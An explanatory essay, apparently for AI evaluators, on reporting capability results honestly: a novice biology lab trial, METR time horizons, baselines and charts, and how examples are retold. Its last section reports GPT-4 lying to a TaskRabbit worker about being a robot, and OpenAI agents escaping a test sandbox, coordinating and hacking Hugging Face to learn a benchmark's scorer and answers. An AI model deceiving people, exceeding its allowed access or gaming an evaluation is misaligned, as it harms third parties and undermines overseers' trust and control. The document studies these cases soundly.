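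This reasoning is sound only if the test is easy for the model as well as for people. Claude Fable 5's failure on the rope puzzles, for example, puts no upper limit on its knowledge of medicine. An evaluator who wants an upper limit should test a skill that the dangerous task requires and that the user couldn't supply.

Another way is to give the model better conditions than any likely attacker would have. The evaluator might turn off the safeguards, provide expert help and keep raising the computing budget until the score stops improving. If the model still fails hundreds of attempts at several versions of the task, she can defend an upper bound on what that version of the model can do with those methods. The bound needs a date, because people may find better methods later. This matters most for a model with public weights, which anyone can keep improving after the report is finished.

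### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A comparison between two groups can mislead much as a zero score can. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be useful for biological weapons. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience worked alone, using low-risk materials, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

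Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that block dangerous answers were off. Participants had a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

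The main measure was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, also gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
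|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference on this task was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues conclude that AI "did improve" cell culture, which is a little too strong, because excluding dropouts can unbalance randomly assigned groups. The trial also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes, and with four independent tests there is a 19% chance that at least one will be significant by chance.

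Other analyses suggest that AI probably gave a modest benefit, but they don't establish one. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

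### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The P value for the main result was 0.759, which means that if AI had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. The P value is not the probability that AI made no difference.

The AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

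The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and at that rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which tests whether AI helps. To show that AI makes no important difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test. She first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In practice, this usually means that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. An evaluator concerned only with danger can use a one-sided version, which tests whether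 the data rule out an increase larger than the margin.

A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 90% interval for the difference in success rates of about −8 to +5 percentage points, so the trial is good evidence against the 21-point improvement it was designed to detect. The trial would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points but failed one with a margin of 3 points. This is only an illustration, because a researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data.

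It still doesn't rule out a doubling, because the true success rate without AI could be well below 6.6%. A rise from 3% to 6%, for example, would double the rate but add only 3 percentage points. Reports should give both the ratio and the difference, because readers may find one reassuring and the other alarming.

Statistics can't determine the margin. Three extra successes per hundred novices would hardly matter for most skills, but might matter a great deal for making a weapon. Small margins also require large trials. If about 6% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial would need nearly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than 3 percentage points. That is about ten times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had.

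### How people read the trial

Journalists and researchers drew different conclusions from the same result. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that the models "didn't significantly help". This is accurate in the statistical sense, but most readers will take "significantly" to mean "much". They would learn more from the counts and a statement that the trial was too small to detect a modest effect.

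Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe two interpretations of the result. Some people took it as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people get only from practice. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much. Others argued that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet.

The trial gives some support to both. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique mattered more than reading about it. But 55% of the novices without AI grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected for a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience for protection, arguing that the simplest route to misuse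 needs only basic laboratory skills.

Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to find out why so few had succeeded at assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, a purely intellectual step where AI should have helped. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main problem.

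But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempts, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56. The models had often given wrong advice, which caused part of the failure that looked like a lack of practical skill.

The 41% is probably too high an estimate of how well everyone else would have done with correct advice, because people who found the right fragments may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway.

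Forecasters took the trial seriously but did not treat it as decisive. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the outcome. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. After learning the result, 65 of them gave a new estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems reasonable, because most had expected a large effect and the trial was good evidence against one.

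### What the trial says about newer models

The trial is weak evidence about any model released since the summer of 2025. GPT-5 became available more than halfway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Participants also didn't get everything they could from the models they had. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model to diagnose the problem.

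Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but it doesn't show how much more, because a novice still has to understand the advice, follow it and do the work by hand.

Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. In a group of 77, that would be about five people instead of four, a difference that a trial of the same size couldn't detect. A useful repeat would need more participants or easier tasks.

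Such trials are also slow. Luca Righetti, who helped run this one, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that evaluators run on each new model. He adds that this schedule would be too slow for releases that a company can't reverse.

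The internet-only results should stay useful for longer, because those participants used no AI. An evaluator with a new model could still use the 6.6% as a rough guide to how often novices succeed without AI under similar conditions, but she would need a new trial to learn how often they succeed with the new model.

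## Choosing numbers, comparisons and charts

An evaluator may run thousands of attempts, but most readers will remember one number from her report, often without the conditions attached to it. The best-documented example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart of time horizons as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. People have misread the chart so often that METR addresses the most common mistakes on its website.

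### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

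METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and the other in 4.5, the task counts as √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours long. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's results:

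chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the value of β.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figure for 80% success, which was only 25 minutes. Together, those two figures imply that β is about 0.8, and the curve then predicts:

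| Human time for the task | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### What the number doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems also wouldn't give a model a 1,000-hour horizon, because METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces.

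A two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model can do every two-hour task. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Outside software, the horizon can be very different. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. *The latest AI scaling graph* criticizes social media posts for treating the result as one about tasks in general. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes the measure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", although GPT-5 had a fair chance of completing tasks several times longer than its horizon.

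A 50% success rate is also far from reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate may be extremely useful to a developer who checks the output and keeps only the successes, but would be disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

The formula's estimate of the horizon at 99%, about 29 seconds for GPT-5, is nearly useless. According to the January note, measuring that horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% of them were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

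The last common mistake is to treat a doubled horizon as a doubled ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. If so, a chart can show that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good.

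### The authors' caveats and an outside critic

One of the paper's main authors wrote the January note because he often saw people overstate the measure's precision. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He stood by the long-run trend, which he considered more important than any single model's horizon.

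The next month, Grace Huckins wrote about the chart for MIT Technology Review in *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. METR's Sydney Von Arx told her that there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph", a remark Thompson also quotes. The researchers who made the graph doubted that their caveats would survive as others passed the results on. AInauten News' summary of Huckins's article, published under the same title, misdescribes the graph as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve.

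The harshest criticism came from Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer. He objected that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, recruited mainly through its staff's professional network, and paid people by the hour. In his view, this made the human times too long and so made the models look too capable. He also noted that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which resemble real work more closely. METR had not commented when the article appeared.

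His best evidence came from METR's own tests of people on problems in its code, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take someone who knows the project between 17 minutes and an hour.

But Witkin went too far in concluding that nobody could draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. One reader replied that "the correct amount to update is not zero". Success rates on messier tasks were lower, but Kwa and colleagues found that they had improved at a similar pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested the objection about human times. As Witkin said, METR's intervals had treated those times as exact. Including their uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%, and a consistent error in the times as large as the typical difference between people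 would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler also found an error that made the models' horizons too short, whereas Witkin had worried about one that made them too long. METR leaves out failed attempts when it averages how long people take on a task, and only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks had succeeded. If someone works for eight hours and fails, that is evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's author had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

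The trend is much better supported than any individual time horizon. But no one has tested whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks would look too short compared with short ones, which could change the doubling time.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version for METR on 20 November 2026, under a title warning that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

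The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In an analysis of the older tasks, METR (2026) found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160. Such errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless the estimates are mostly too high or mostly too low.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

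Time horizons for real work inside AI companies are much shorter than the chart might suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared companies' internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher. This is a good reason not to use METR's horizon to forecast how a model will perform in an office. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam compared different tasks and used estimates derived from another index. If the companies based their human times on employees who knew the projects well, that alone could explain much of the gap.

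### Choosing a baseline

Human success rates matter as well as human times. Since people failed almost half of METR's longer tasks, a model that succeeds half the time isn't necessarily worse than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing each model with the human success rate instead of a fixed 50%. The horizon is then the task length at which the model and people succeed equally often.

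The results depend heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, when the comparison is with METR's contractors. On the assumption that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon falls to 35.9 minutes. The horizon is the point where the human and AI curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small shift in either one moves that point enormously. Evaluators who get such a result should publish both curves and leave out the crossing point.

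The writer should choose a baseline that fits the claim. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model scores 60% on a set of laboratory questions, while specialists score 50%, the previous model 58%, and novices with internet search 57%. The previous model and the novices also beat the specialists, which suggests that the questions mostly test how well someone can look things up. Reporting only that the new model "beats the experts" would be true, but it would alarm readers without giving them this context. If the claim is about helping novices, the comparison with novices using search should come first.

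The same applies to METR's contractors. Someone deciding whether to replace an experienced employee should compare the model with that employee. An attacker breaking into an unfamiliar network doesn't have an employee's experience of it, so a skilled outsider may be the fairer comparison for a hacking test.

A report should also describe the people it calls "experts." METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but some worked on tasks outside their specialty. The report should state how many experts took part, how the evaluator found them, whether the tasks matched their field, what tools and time they had, how much they were paid, and how many attempts failed.

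### One try or many

If a model succeeds on 30% of independent tries, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The 30% figure is relevant to unattended work, while the 97% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Both scores are legitimate, but a chart that compares one model's single-try score with another's best-of-ten score is misleading.

An evaluator also shouldn't calculate the second figure from an average over many tasks. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks near its horizon shows why. Suppose one model has a 50% chance on every task, while another always solves a third of them, never solves another third and has a 50% chance on the rest:

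| | Average on one try | Tasks solved at least once in ten tries | Tasks solved on all ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Mixed record | 50% | 67% | 33% |

Both models have the same single-try score, but extra tries help the first model far more. The second is more dependable on the tasks it can do. The evaluator needs to run repeated tries, count results task by task, and report how many tries each model had.

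### What an interval covers

AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts had a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would get three or more successes in only about 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely. With ten times as many attempts and the same proportion of successes (30 in 100), the interval would be about 21 to 40%, which is only about three times narrower.

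That interval reflects chance variation on one task but not the differences between tasks. To account for those differences, METR recomputes its results thousands of times, each time randomly selecting groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at those tasks. The spread of the results gives the interval. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and it often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

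A report that compares two models on the same tasks should say how many tasks each model solved that the other did not. Suppose both attempt 100 tasks once, and model A solves 60 while model B solves 50. Their separate intervals, about 50 to 70% and 40 to 60%, overlap, but the strength of the evidence that A is better depends on which tasks each model solved. If A solved everything that B solved and ten more tasks, the chance that all ten differences would favour the same model, if the two were equally good, is only about 0.2%. If instead A alone solved 35 tasks and B alone solved 25, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

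### When a test is saturated

Saturation made some early comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview misleading, and it had already affected time-horizon estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally because few of METR's tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail.

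When a model is near the top of a test, small decisions by the analyst can change its result a lot. Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR also tried counting all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its horizon fell to 9 hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and push its 50% point, which is the horizon, towards longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and moved that point back towards shorter tasks.

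The figures for 80% success are even less settled. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double them for recent models, whereas *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are roughly ten times too high. An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the success rates she observed on short, medium and long tasks.

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The notice was the right response, but replacing the exact points above 16 hours with a label such as "beyond what this test can measure" would have been even better. When a test is saturated, the evaluator can report a lower limit and the number of unsolved tasks, after checking that those tasks are possible. The evaluator shouldn't describe a small gain near the ceiling as evidence that progress has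 slowed.

New tasks are the real solution, but they are expensive. Witkin says the contractors are paid $50 to $100 an hour. At $75, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $3,000. If half the attempts fail and METR wants three successes, each task costs $18,000, and a hundred of them cost $1.8 million before bonuses. This is presumably one reason METR now relies so much on estimates. It could check how accurate they are by measuring human times on a smaller set of long tasks.

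### How readers understand numbers and charts

Experiments on intervals, frequencies and charts have mostly used topics such as medicine and economics. None of the five below used AI results, so applying their findings to capability reports is an extrapolation.

Intervals confuse even trained readers. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, asked 473 researchers who had published scientific articles to move two averages on a chart until the difference between them was just statistically significant. Many placed them wrongly, and many did not realize that the correct placement depends on whether both averages come from the same participants. Readers could make the same mistake when comparing two models tested on the same tasks. It is therefore safer to print the interval for the difference between the models than to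 expect readers to work it out from two error bars.

Evaluators can probably report uncertainty as a numerical range without losing much of their readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. When the uncertainty was given as a numerical range, people noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly.

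Giving frequencies instead of probabilities can make some calculations easier. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems about what a positive test result meant. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. The advantage comes from tying every count to the same starting group. For example, of every 100 serious-looking flaws that Mythos Preview reported and reviewers checked, about 91 were real and 62 were serious. This wording makes it clear that the 62 is a share of the 100, not of the 91. For a simple success rate, the advantage of writing "3 of 10 attempts" is that it shows how small the test was.

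A chart's scale also affects how well readers understand it. METR's best-known chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the horizon by the same amount, so steady doubling looks like a straight line. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same death figures on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the ordinary scale answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. But an ordinary scale would squash all the early models' horizons against the bottom of METR's chart. An evaluator who needs a logarithmic scale should label several points with their actual values and state in the caption how much each step multiplies the value.

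Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar graphs depicting averages are perceptually misinterpreted*, found that when a bar showed an average, people judged values inside the bar to be more likely than values equally far above its top. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, a bar from zero to 30% might therefore make low success rates seem more likely than they are. A dot with a line for the interval avoids this.

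### Showing varied tasks

An average hides how much a model's ability varies between tasks, which is what readers most need to see. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five quite different tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. An average across tasks like these would not show whether the model was better at engineering or at judgement. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside the time horizon. One shows each model's chance of success at every task length. The other plots each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes people, so readers can see how often a task that is quick for people is hard for a model.

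A hypothetical report on hacking could use a table like this one, based on 20 tasks of each kind and ten tries at each:

| Kind of task | Model, average on one try | Tasks the model solved at least once | Specialists, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 82% | 19 of 20 | 70% |
| Building an exploit | 31% | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Avoiding detection | 4% | 3 of 20 | 40% |

The model is better than the specialists at finding flaws but very poor at avoiding detection. A reader who saw only the overall averages, 39% for the model and 52% for the specialists, would conclude that the model was somewhat worse than a specialist. A defender could learn from the separate rows that monitoring might stop this model, and that specialists who can already avoid detection might gain a lot from its help in finding flaws.

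## Presenting examples and wording the summary

Many people know a capability report only through one striking example that someone else retells in a sentence or two. The evaluator chooses the example and writes the first version of those sentences, so she has some influence over what these people hear.

### Why one example can outweigh a table

Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to sample bias*, showed people a videotaped interview with a prison guard, who was humane in one version and harsh in the other. People who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than people who saw the harsh one. It made little difference whether viewers were told that the guard was typical or highly unusual. This suggests that labelling an example as unusual won't stop readers from generalising from it.

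In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020), Freling, Yang and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when the subject engaged people's emotions, as a severe threat or a health problem does, and less persuasive when it didn't. A report about biological weapons or hacking probably engages readers' emotions too.

A reader also can't tell from an example how hard someone looked for it. Suppose one model does something alarming in 1 run out of 10, and another does it in 1 run out of 1,000. An evaluator who picks a single run at random from each is 100 times as likely to see the behaviour in the first model. But if she searches 1,000 runs of each for the most alarming one, she will almost certainly find an example from the first model, and she has a 63% chance of finding one from the second (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The two transcripts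 may look identical.

Some examples are even more persuasive because readers project human traits onto the model. A person needs social skill to deceive a stranger, so a reader who sees a model do it may assume the model can do everything else a cunning person can.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says ARC found it "ineffective" at all three. OpenAI illustrated the tests with a few events from one of them. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse, then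 replied that it had a vision impairment.

The full transcript is much less impressive. ARC Evals (later METR), which ran the test, published it afterwards as *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers had told the model to hire a human and given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browsing tool, so a researcher did the clicking and typing and described each page to it in text.

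The worker opened an account for the model on a CAPTCHA-solving service, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed giving the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have had the same trouble with images. A researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. Without this hint, the worker might never have had a reason to ask about robots. The model wrote the lie itself, and the worker sent the solution, but the CAPTCHA had already expired. The model still had not logged in when the researcher ended the run.

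The first news stories could not mention this help because OpenAI had left it out. Vice's headline was *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*. The article did say that some details were unclear, and it included ARC's "ineffective" finding near the end.

Other writers added their own errors. Futurism called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control". It also wrote that the model "was prompted" not to reveal that it was a robot, perhaps misreading OpenAI's statement that the model reasoned this way "when prompted to reason out loud". The article exaggerated the model's independence but denied that the model had made its one important choice, to hide that it was a robot. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* described the model as pretending to be a blind worker on the site, when it was actually the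 customer.

Scholars have also drawn broad conclusions from the example. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes the researcher's hint but still treats the run as a demonstration of "generality and agency", though one plausible excuse from GPT-4 is weak evidence for either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) restores most of the human help to the account and correctly adds that the lie was the model's own choice. But it concludes that GPT-4 was "fully capable of getting humans to do things for it", which is too strong for a single run with a paid worker.

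Dismissing the example because people helped would be just as wrong. Nobody told GPT-4 to lie, and it produced a believable lie at the right moment. The run shows that the model could do this at least once, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could carry out such a scheme by itself. ARC Evals later tested agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude without helping them past obstacles, and the agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks.

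### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on the ExploitGym benchmark, with refusals reduced and its usual filters turned off. The models had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

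The next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI. So did a Reuters story that FBC News ran as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). OpenAI's announcement contained neither "rogue" nor "escaped". Fatimah also left out the reduced refusals. *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026) quoted a much stronger headline: "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation."

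Two fuller accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote the second.

The incident was larger than the early stories about "an agent" had implied. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 communicated through a message board they had improvised. About 700 of these, more than half, joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, that is no more than 3.5% of them. But of the 533 that were active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined. Joining was therefore rare overall but common among agents that used the board. A reader who saw only the 3.5%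 would miss how common it was on the board, and one who saw only the 90% would think that nearly any agent would join.

The later accounts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In July, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, summarised it as cheating "by stealing the answers", a fair reading of OpenAI's first announcement. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, so the two accounts differ in emphasis, but both describe the agents as cheating. OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their scores.

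Test conditions mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. That helps predict when agents will behave this way, but the early coverage didn't include it because OpenAI had not yet worked it out.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes people who dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt, or argued that software without agency was nothing to worry about. In October, Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents had coordinated "as they were instructed to do". Both August accounts contradict this.

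Higgins was right that some commentators had gone too far. He quotes one who saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages. The agents did divide up work and follow coordinators, but they also ignored each other's requests and got in each other's way. Higgins was also right that the independent investigation was limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July and did not assess the company's safeguards.

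The corrected scale appeared in some headlines, such as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. But anyone who read only the July coverage would overestimate how rebellious the agents were and underestimate how many took part.

### What to print with an example

In both cases, readers drew the wrong conclusion because they didn't know how often the behaviour occurred, what instructions the model had, what people did, or why someone chose to publish the example.

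| | GPT-4 and TaskRabbit | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happened | One published run, with no success rate | About 700 agents, out of tens of thousands |
| Instructions to the model | Hire a person to open an account | Exploit software in a test, with no instruction to attack Hugging Face |
| What people did | Supplied an account and money, operated the browser and wrote one step of the reasoning | Reduced the models' refusals and set some tasks that were impossible, but did not direct the attack |
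| Reason for publishing | To illustrate a type of test | Another company had suffered a real break-in |

The introduction to OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* warns that its examples are "cherry picked" and that a single example is not enough to show the breadth of a problem. But the TaskRabbit story comes many pages later, and Vice didn't repeat the warning.

A better version would have put everything in the example: "In one run, which we chose because it shows deception, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment. We had told it to hire someone, given it money, operated its browser and suggested asking the worker for help. We did not tell it to lie. It failed to log in." This is about 50 words long, and anyone who copies it will include the conditions.

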